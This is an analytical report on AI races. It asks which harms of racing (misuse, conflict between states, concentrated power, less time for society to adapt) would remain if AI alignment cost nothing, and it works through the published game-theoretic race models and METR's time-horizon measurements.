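# Harms of an AI race that remain when alignment costs nothing

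## The alignment tax and what it would mean for alignment to be free

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will get there first. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The states most often discussed are the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation but think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, AI well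 beyond the human level. Fear can still sustain a race, because a developer who wrongly believes that a rival is close will hurry as much as one who is right.

RAND, a US research institute, counts five AI contests between nations: to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem and to manage its risks. The dangers people associate with racing come mostly from the contest to build the most capable systems and, to a lesser degree, from the military one. Some definitions of a race also include the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes competitors whose haste raises the risk that "they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This assumes that racing is dangerous, which is the question at issue, so it is better to define a race by the fear of a rival and leave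 its effects open.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, or good values more broadly. A misaligned system pursues aims that neither group intended. The alignment tax is the extra time or money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make a system aligned. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

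In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike describes a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at some task), a development tax (staff, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers) and a time-to-deployment tax (the time it takes to turn a trained model into an aligned one). For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, this took about nine months. Later, OpenAI could reuse code and data to produce a fairly good model within three months.

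Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a difference between two scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on a full set of human preferences about helpfulness raised its alignment score from 61.64 to 65.40 and cut its average on five general tests from 76.86 to 71.51, a tax of 5.35 points. Training on a random subset of the same data kept 3.16 of the 3.76 points gained, with a tax of 2.09 points, so the tax depends a good deal on the method. The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions over the raw GPT-3, which was more than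 a hundred times larger.

### The usual argument and the step that drops out

Suppose Lab A finishes training a model in January and Lab B finishes a comparable one in February. Lab A spends three months on alignment and releases its model in April, while Lab B spends no time on alignment and releases in February. Lab A's one-month lead has become a two-month deficit. Lab A can regain its one-month lead by skipping alignment too, but then both labs sell systems that nobody has aligned.

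The usual argument against racing generalises this:

1. Racing rewards speed, because whoever arrives first expects to gain customers, military strength or influence over what follows.
2. Alignment costs speed, or money and performance that a developer could have turned into speed.
3. So developers who fear losing skimp on alignment, and rivals who see or expect this do the same.
4. Misaligned systems result, and they do more damage the more capable they are.

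Askell (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead companies to invest less than they otherwise would in systems that are safe, secure and good for society. The evidence that people in a race behave this way is only suggestive. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them one step forward, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's private risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

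The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than players facing 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more when behind, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment made safe play slower by design, so it provides evidence about whether people skimp on safety when it slows them down, but it cannot show that safety is in fact slower.

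Developers under competitive pressure don't always skimp on alignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that legal liability, coordination between competitors and the commercial value of a reliable product can all offset that pressure.

Free alignment is the supposition that the alignment tax is zero and that every developer builds systems that try to do what their users want. Under this supposition, alignment doesn't slow development. The closest case in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* is "No Tax", in which aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. But developers are still rewarded for speed. If Lab A releases an aligned model in January and Lab B releases one in February, Lab B is still a month behind and still wants to be first. Formal race models can describe more exactly how it will respond.

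Free alignment is a thought experiment, since alignment in 2026 is neither solved nor free. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*). We can suppose that alignment is free to see how much of the case against racing depends on misalignment. Much of that case may not depend on it. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: that a rival overtakes you, that the race sets off a war, and that humans lose control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names great-power conflict, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy. Loss of control is the only danger on either list that is about misalignment.

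### Systems that obey and systems that may refuse

An aligned system does what somebody wants, but the term doesn't specify who that is or what they want. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what the person directing it wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. It has value alignment if it acts on good principles of its own, so it may refuse a harmful instruction.

Pachocki makes nearly the same distinction. In that essay, goal alignment is the question "does the AI try to accomplish the goal set before it?" Value alignment is the ability to hold to high-level principles and apply them sensibly when objectives conflict or when somebody tries to subvert the system. Pachocki concedes that the boundary can be blurry, since serving a goal well means working out the intentions and values behind it, and adds that the long-term importance of alignment research lies mainly in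 value alignment. Still, the two differ quite sharply in the cases that matter for a race. Suppose an official asks an AI system to identify and discredit everyone organising against the government. A system with intent alignment alone could understand the intention perfectly, and it would carry out the request.

So free intent alignment does not reduce misuse, which is harm that a person does through an AI system working as that person intends. It may make misuse more dependable. Pachocki expects that a very capable agent trained for malicious acts would likely go beyond what its operator intended, which gives the operator some reason to hesitate. Free intent alignment removes that reason. Likewise, if a company's leaders or a head of state wanted AI systems to help them seize power, the systems would comply competently.

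Free value alignment would narrow both problems. One existing attempt at value alignment is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Claude is also meant to refuse harmful requests from Anthropic itself, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*. If every frontier model reliably behaved like that, a would-be dictator would find it much harder to get help.

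Value alignment leaves open whose principles a system should follow and who may change them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges that "there is no single moral or social norm" for a system to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, observes that the constitution does not settle who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. A developer that can rewrite its model's principles can in the end make the model serve the developer. Value alignment then moves the problem of power from the people who give instructions to the smaller group who write the principles. Rival governments would presumably also want different principles, and two systems that each follow their own principles faithfully could still end up on opposite sides of a war.

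From here on, this report assumes that intent alignment is free, which is a weaker assumption than free value alignment. Free value alignment is worth considering where it would change the answer.

### Costs that stay in place

Safety would still cost money if alignment were free, because developers also pay to prevent misuse and to secure model weights. Misuse safeguards include filters that block requests for help with a weapon. Weights are the trained parameters that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI lists monitoring and information security as layers of protection separate from the training that teaches a model values and instructions, and each has its own budget.

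Leike's example of a performance tax is a misuse safeguard. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, an image generator, with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and gained wider adoption, though Leike warns that the products differed in other ways too. Customers disliked a system that declined to do what they wanted. From the user's side, a filter limits intent alignment, and perfecting intent alignment would not reduce the competitive disadvantage of having one.

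The usual argument therefore still applies if "alignment" is replaced with "safeguards": racing rewards speed and safeguards slow development, so racers skimp on safeguards. The result is stolen weights and well-equipped criminals, even with no misaligned systems. Miles Brundage's essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) makes part of this argument, warning that cutting corners on the way to AGI could lead to misuse or violent conflict as well as accidents. Value alignment offers only limited protection here. OpenAI notes that a malicious party could modify a model whose weights are widely available, for instance by training it further. Such a party would want to remove the principles that the developer trained into the model.

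### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides risks into accidents, misuse and structural risk, which helps to sort the harms that remain when alignment is free. Accidents are harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Misuse is people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that analysts had covered these two well but had neglected structural risk, which is harm that arises when a technology changes the situation between actors so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and all at once or not at all, and on one prominent but contested account this helped to start and widen the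 war.

They also propose telling the categories apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is the malicious person's behaviour, and for an accident, it is the careless engineer's. When the risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the danger roughly the same.

Free alignment empties most of the accident category. Some accidents remain, because a system that is trying to help can still be mistaken about the facts or about what its user meant. The four harms that make up the rest of the case against racing fall outside it:

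- Less time for governments and society to adapt is a structural harm. It needs no villain and no malfunction.
- Conflict between states is mostly structural as well, and close to the railway example.
- The faster spread of dangerous capabilities does its damage through misuse, but the reasons for the spread can be structural, as when competitors hurry their releases.
- Concentrated power can be misuse, if a leader sets out to seize it, or structural, if AI simply favours whichever company is already biggest.

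These labels describe causes, and one event can have several. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in an accident whose cause was largely structural. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars.

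### What racing itself adds

A harm can remain when alignment is free and still have nothing to do with racing. Advanced AI might displace clerical workers or help a terrorist even if one unhurried laboratory built it. The test for each mechanism is therefore whether the harm would be just as large without a race. If the same jobs would disappear over fifteen years without a race and over five with one, the race is responsible for the ten lost years of adjustment but not for the job losses themselves. Holden Karnofsky, in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, uses a related filter, asking what advanced AI changes "beyond just speeding up what's going to happen anyway". Here the speeding up has to be counted, because it is part of the harm attributed to a race.

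Leike notes that each day of delay costs a developer revenue even when it has no competitor, provided customers are waiting. A fair comparison between a world with a race and one without should therefore keep this commercial pressure and remove only the fear of a rival. A race could also make the world safer overall. Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House collection as Brundage, argues that the danger lies largely in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If she is right, getting through that period faster might reduce the danger.

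Three features of a race could make a harm worse: a fast pace, small leads, and hostility. Capabilities arrive sooner and closer together. Small leads leave developers and states little time to pause. A developer two years ahead of the next can stop for six months to secure its weights, but a developer only one month ahead would lose its lead. Hostility means each side treats the other's gain as its own loss and has little reason to share warnings or trust an agreement.

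Rivals can be close in capability without being hostile, as when two friendly companies are nearly level, and hostile states can be years apart. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and find that the combination matters. The state that is behind gambles on a risky technology when the rivals are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader. When hostility is moderate or the state is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up. Small leads are not bad in every respect, because a leader who is one month ahead has little room for caution but also little chance of dominating everyone else.

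## What race models predict when safety costs nothing

A race model is a game in the mathematical sense. Its authors specify what each competitor can do and how much each outcome is worth to it. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work starts from, and it became a journal article in 2016. It works like this:

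1. There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value in that range equally likely.
3. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
4. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
5. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
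6. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can add up to ten. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful team, however skilled.

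Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e, but only when the AI works, so the gain is ε × se/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The cost is ε/n.

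The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(ne), so the teams choose that level of safety. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%.

In this model, less enmity between teams always means less danger. Adding teams increases the danger if teams know nothing about capabilities or if they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the danger is lowest when no team knows even its own capability. When every team knows every other team's capability, a leader with a rival close behind has to drop some precautions to stay ahead.

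### Lowering the price of safety

In the published model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. To reduce this penalty, we can multiply s by a tax coefficient k, so that a team's score becomes c − ks. This change and the results that follow from it are extensions of the published model.

Lowering safety by ε now raises a team's score by only kε, so its chance of winning rises by kε/μ. The team gains ε × kse/μ and still loses ε/n. The teams therefore settle on s = μ/(kne), and full safety is an equilibrium whenever k is at most μ/(ne). Larger cuts in safety don't help either, since each unit given up adds at most k/μ to the chance of winning and loses the team at least 1/n. Setting k = 1 recovers the published result. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, a tax of 0.2 or less removes all danger.

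So alignment doesn't have to be free for the danger to disappear. It only has to be cheap, at least when the teams are ignorant of one another. The same coefficient can go into the published formulas for better-informed teams, and there a cheap tax is much less reassuring. These are the probabilities of disaster for the same five teams:

| Tax k | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
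|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (published model) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.02% | 12% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by ke. If the top two are almost level, even a tiny tax tempts the runner-up to undercut the leader. Real developers fall between the columns, since they can see one another's released models but not unreleased ones. For them, a small tax probably leaves some danger, and only a tax of zero removes it regardless of what they know.

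But safeguards against misuse and theft would still cost something, and they could also count as precautions in this model. If they cost 0.4 after alignment became free, the five ignorant teams would choose s = 0.5, and half of all races would end in disaster.

### The loss that remains

When every precaution is free, each team wins with probability 1/n and receives 1, or loses with probability (n−1)/n and receives 1 − e. These payoffs come from setting safety to 1 in the formula from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later paper that builds on the same model. Each team's expected payoff is 1 − e(n−1)/n, which is e(n−1)/n less than it would get from certain victory. With five teams and e = 1, the shortfall is 0.8, so each team expects to lose most of the value of winning even with no risk of disaster, because another team will probably win.

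In that term, a company that loses customers and a country that falls under foreign domination could both have e = 1. The term also counts only the teams, so people outside the race have no payoff, however the winner treats them. If the five teams merge into one, the loss falls from 0.8 to zero, although one team now holds all the power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, which makes sense when the only shared harm is a disaster.

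The expected loss would also be the same if five teams worked slowly towards the same single prize. The 0.8 therefore measures the effect of having one winner and several enemies, rather than anything added by racing itself.

The model leaves out several of the harms that remain when alignment costs nothing. Everyone chooses once and there are no dates, so the model cannot show society having too little time to adapt. The losing teams drop out, so nobody copies or steals the winner's system. No team can attack another. Its prediction of no danger at k = 0 therefore means only that nobody will skimp on precautions.

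### Why restraint can become harder

Teams in this model also cannot decide whether to race. A simpler game can show whether free alignment makes racing more attractive. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If either state races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 10. This reduces each state's expected payoff by 10p in every cell except mutual restraint.

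If p is 0.2, racing alone is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state wants to break a working agreement. But if the other state races, restraint yields −2 and racing yields −1, since the disaster threatens both states either way. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The difficulty is trust, because each state would restrain itself if it were confident that the other would. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in roughly this position.

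If alignment costs nothing and misalignment was the only source of the disaster, then p = 0. A state that races now gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races, so racing is better whatever the other state does. This turns the trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1, though both would get 3 if they held back.

The change comes at p = 0.1, but restraint gets harder as p falls toward that value. A state should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above 1/(10p). This threshold is 50% when p is 0.2, about 67% when p is 0.15, and 100% when p is 0.1.

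Free alignment can make the two states better off. It raises each one's payoff from −1 to 1 if they would otherwise have raced at p = 0.2, but lowers it from 3 to 1 if they would otherwise have restrained themselves. With these numbers, free alignment leaves them worse off on average only if they had a better than even chance of achieving restraint without it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a more general condition. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability x < 0.5. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is smaller, mutual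 restraint is stable as well as mutual acceleration.

Suppose x = 0.3 and A − B = 10, for a gain of 2. A shared cost of 3 then makes restraint stable. But if misalignment accounts for 2 of those 3 points, alignment that costs nothing lowers the shared cost to 1, and each country does better by accelerating. The remaining point could be the risk of misuse or of conflict between great powers, both of which Abraham and colleagues include in c.

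Katja Grace, who has long doubted that AI is an arms race, compares the competition to build it to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates (*AI as a Trojan horse race*, 2026). Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city gains nothing by being first to let soldiers in. If alignment cost nothing, the horses would be guaranteed to contain treasure, which would remove what is probably the best selfish argument against hurrying.

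Danger does not always stop people from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Racing is the best reply to a racer at p = 0.2 for the same reason.

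### What restraint is worth when nothing can go wrong

The restraint game's results depend mostly on the assumption that, even at p = 0, mutual restraint is worth 3 points and mutual racing is worth 1. The two-point difference cannot be due to misalignment, so it must represent some other harm from racing, such as a higher risk of war or less time for society to adjust.

Models without such a gap predict a better outcome. If c is zero in Abraham and colleagues' single-round game, both countries still accelerate, but each gets the same payoff as it would if both held back. Neither country loses anything by racing, so there is no dilemma.

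In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms may even do better by racing. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, and α is the larger. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

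- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent mutual restraint is impossible.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If alignment were free, the hazard would be zero, so the firms would race. Both would also be better off racing, because equal progress would raise their profits with no risk of disaster.

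In the same model, faster safety research favours restraint, which may seem to contradict this. A higher g lowers both cutoffs because a firm that limits its development to the pace of safety research gives up less growth. But as g approaches 1, that pace approaches full speed, so very fast safety research, like a hazard of zero, would not give the rest of society more time.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a paper on rewarding and punishing racers, treats fast, unsafe development as better for the whole population when the risk of a setback or disaster is low compared with the speed gained. In that case, it counts punishing such development as over-regulation. This follows if disasters are the only harm from speed. But if racing also makes war more likely, for example, the calculation omits a harm that free alignment does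 not reduce.

The effect of free alignment depends mainly on how large the gap between 3 and 1 is in reality. If it is small, free alignment solves most of the problem of racing. If it is large, fear of misalignment may have been giving states a reason to hold back that also protected them from other harms, and free alignment would remove that reason.

### Beliefs, repeated play and verification

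States respond to the danger they believe in, and some may never have believed there was much. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, calculates how likely states must think doom is for restraint to make sense. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the probability "definitely non-zero". The views of heads of government are harder to know.

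A leader who believes p is zero already faces a prisoner's dilemma, so free alignment would not change that leader's incentives. If one state believes p is zero and the other believes it is 0.2, the first will race, and the second will race too because it expects this. Even if alignment were free, a state might doubt that its rival had solved it, and would then keep acting as though p were high.

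Restraint can also survive a prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly. Suppose p is zero, the states choose again every year, and each will race forever once the other has broken the agreement (a "grim trigger"). A state that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 this year, but 2 less in every later year. Restraint holds if each state values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's, which is a weak condition.

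Restraint is harder to sustain if the race can end. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, and in the repeated version of their game its arrival ends play. Restraint is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries gain more from steady progress than from mutual acceleration. If one country could win the race by cheating for a single year, the other could not punish it afterward.

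In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a grim trigger can't sustain restraint when the hazard is near zero. Both firms then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the threat of racing deters neither.

The punishment also depends on somebody noticing the breach. Fudenberg and Koh examine firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. When the hazard is in the middle range and can never rise too high, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and have no agreement to enforce. More information seems to help states that are trying to keep an agreement.

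### Safety improvements that invite more risk

The cost of alignment will probably fall gradually, and partial progress can have effects that complete success would not. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about states that deploy a technology before they understand it. In each round, a state can wait and learn, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

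Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state deploys it, but it also makes states readier to deploy it. This second effect is risk compensation, familiar from drivers who go faster once they have better brakes. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, the behaviour changes abruptly with the risk of deploying the powerful version:

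- Above about 20%, the safest equilibrium has both states wait. If the state that is behind catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still waits, but both deploy the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Making the technology safer can roughly quadruple the overall danger. Using the example's other settings, we calculate that lowering the deployment risk from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

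If deployment carried no risk at all, no disaster could result, however eagerly states deployed. But solving alignment would not remove all the risk in this model, because its disasters include terrorists obtaining weapons and unintended nuclear war as well as malfunctions. If misalignment accounts for 5 percentage points of a 21% risk, for example, free alignment lowers the risk to 16%, which is the same change that made the race more dangerous.

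The effect depends on circumstances. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful systems, in which case a safety improvement just makes those systems safer. The same three researchers helped build an interactive version of this kind of model, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The app centers on a scenario in which a breakthrough lets developers align many but not all AI systems with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

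Risk can also lead firms to wait for a rival to deploy first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. If deployment carried no safety risk, firms would have less to learn by waiting, and more of them would presumably deploy at once.

Cheaper computing power has similarly mixed effects. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), its effect on developers' safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as they use more of it. If performance improves faster, a subsidy meant for safety may mostly fund performance.

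Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs passing through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's illustrative figures, racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power each could devote to research, they would take 69 months, with a probability of about 4%. The labs race partly for the commercial prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. The prize explains 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation.

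The catastrophe in this model is misalignment, so alignment that cost nothing would remove both the catastrophe and the labs' reason to slow down. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize to win, because they prefer earlier profits. A common rule would not slow them much either. Gan chooses the rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out losses to anyone else. The 69 months are the labs' response to the danger of misalignment, and the model does not estimate how long everyone else would need.

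## Less time for governments and society to adapt

Governments, employers and schools respond to a new AI capability in a series of steps:

1. A developer releases a system that can do something new.
2. People use the system, and others notice the effects.
3. Somebody designs a response, such as a law, a security fix or a new way of examining students.
4. The people who have to approve the response agree to it.
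5. The response takes effect.

Racing shortens the time between one capability and the next but does little to speed up steps 2 to 5. Close rivalry between two companies doesn't make a parliament pass laws faster. Suppose a response takes 18 months. If an important capability arrives every two years, society finishes each response before it needs the next. If one arrives every six months, three more have arrived by the time the first response takes effect. If the same officials have to deal with each in turn, the backlog keeps growing, even when every AI system does exactly what its user wants.

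*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of use. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish this from restricting who may build or obtain the capability, which they think becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. A society can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage. Against election manipulation, a state might ban AI impersonations of candidates, help voters check whether a recording is genuine, and have a procedure for rerunning a vote. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle that a society has to repeat as capabilities change. A race with many developers therefore increases the need for adaptation and leaves less time for it.

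### Acting too early or too late

Legislators can't solve this problem just by starting earlier. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem he described is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing course is hard. The best time to act is after evidence of harm appears but before the technology becomes entrenched, and a race can shorten that interval.

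Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He accepts that governments often have good reasons to move slowly, because their powers are grave, but he calls the mismatch in speed "very painful".

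In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought future models might help somebody make biological weapons, but it couldn't say exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then might have required the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules. Amodei writes that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements is very likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

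Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The evidence could then guide stricter rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough to justify mandatory testing of frontier models, and worried that policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

Waiting for evidence was probably sensible, but it took about two years. The faster capabilities advance, the more harmful a wait of that length becomes.

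### A law that takes 24 months

A measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can be used to roughly estimate this lost time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about four minutes.

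Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(24/d) while a legislature spends 24 months passing a law and bringing it into force:

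| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold | about 11 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks |

At the faster pace, 11-fold growth would take about 12 months instead of 24, so legislators would have to finish in about half the time to face no more growth than at the slower pace.

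Twenty-four months is a realistic estimate of how long a fairly quick legislature takes to put an AI law into effect. A California senator introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. The state's narrower transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill appeared.

### What the hundredfold figure leaves out

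A horizon 100 times as long doesn't mean that AI can do 100 times as much work or harm. METR (2026) notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and one model that could handle hours of programming had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

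METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. In the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

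Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If horizons on real work grow more slowly than the extrapolations, legislators have more time than the table suggests.

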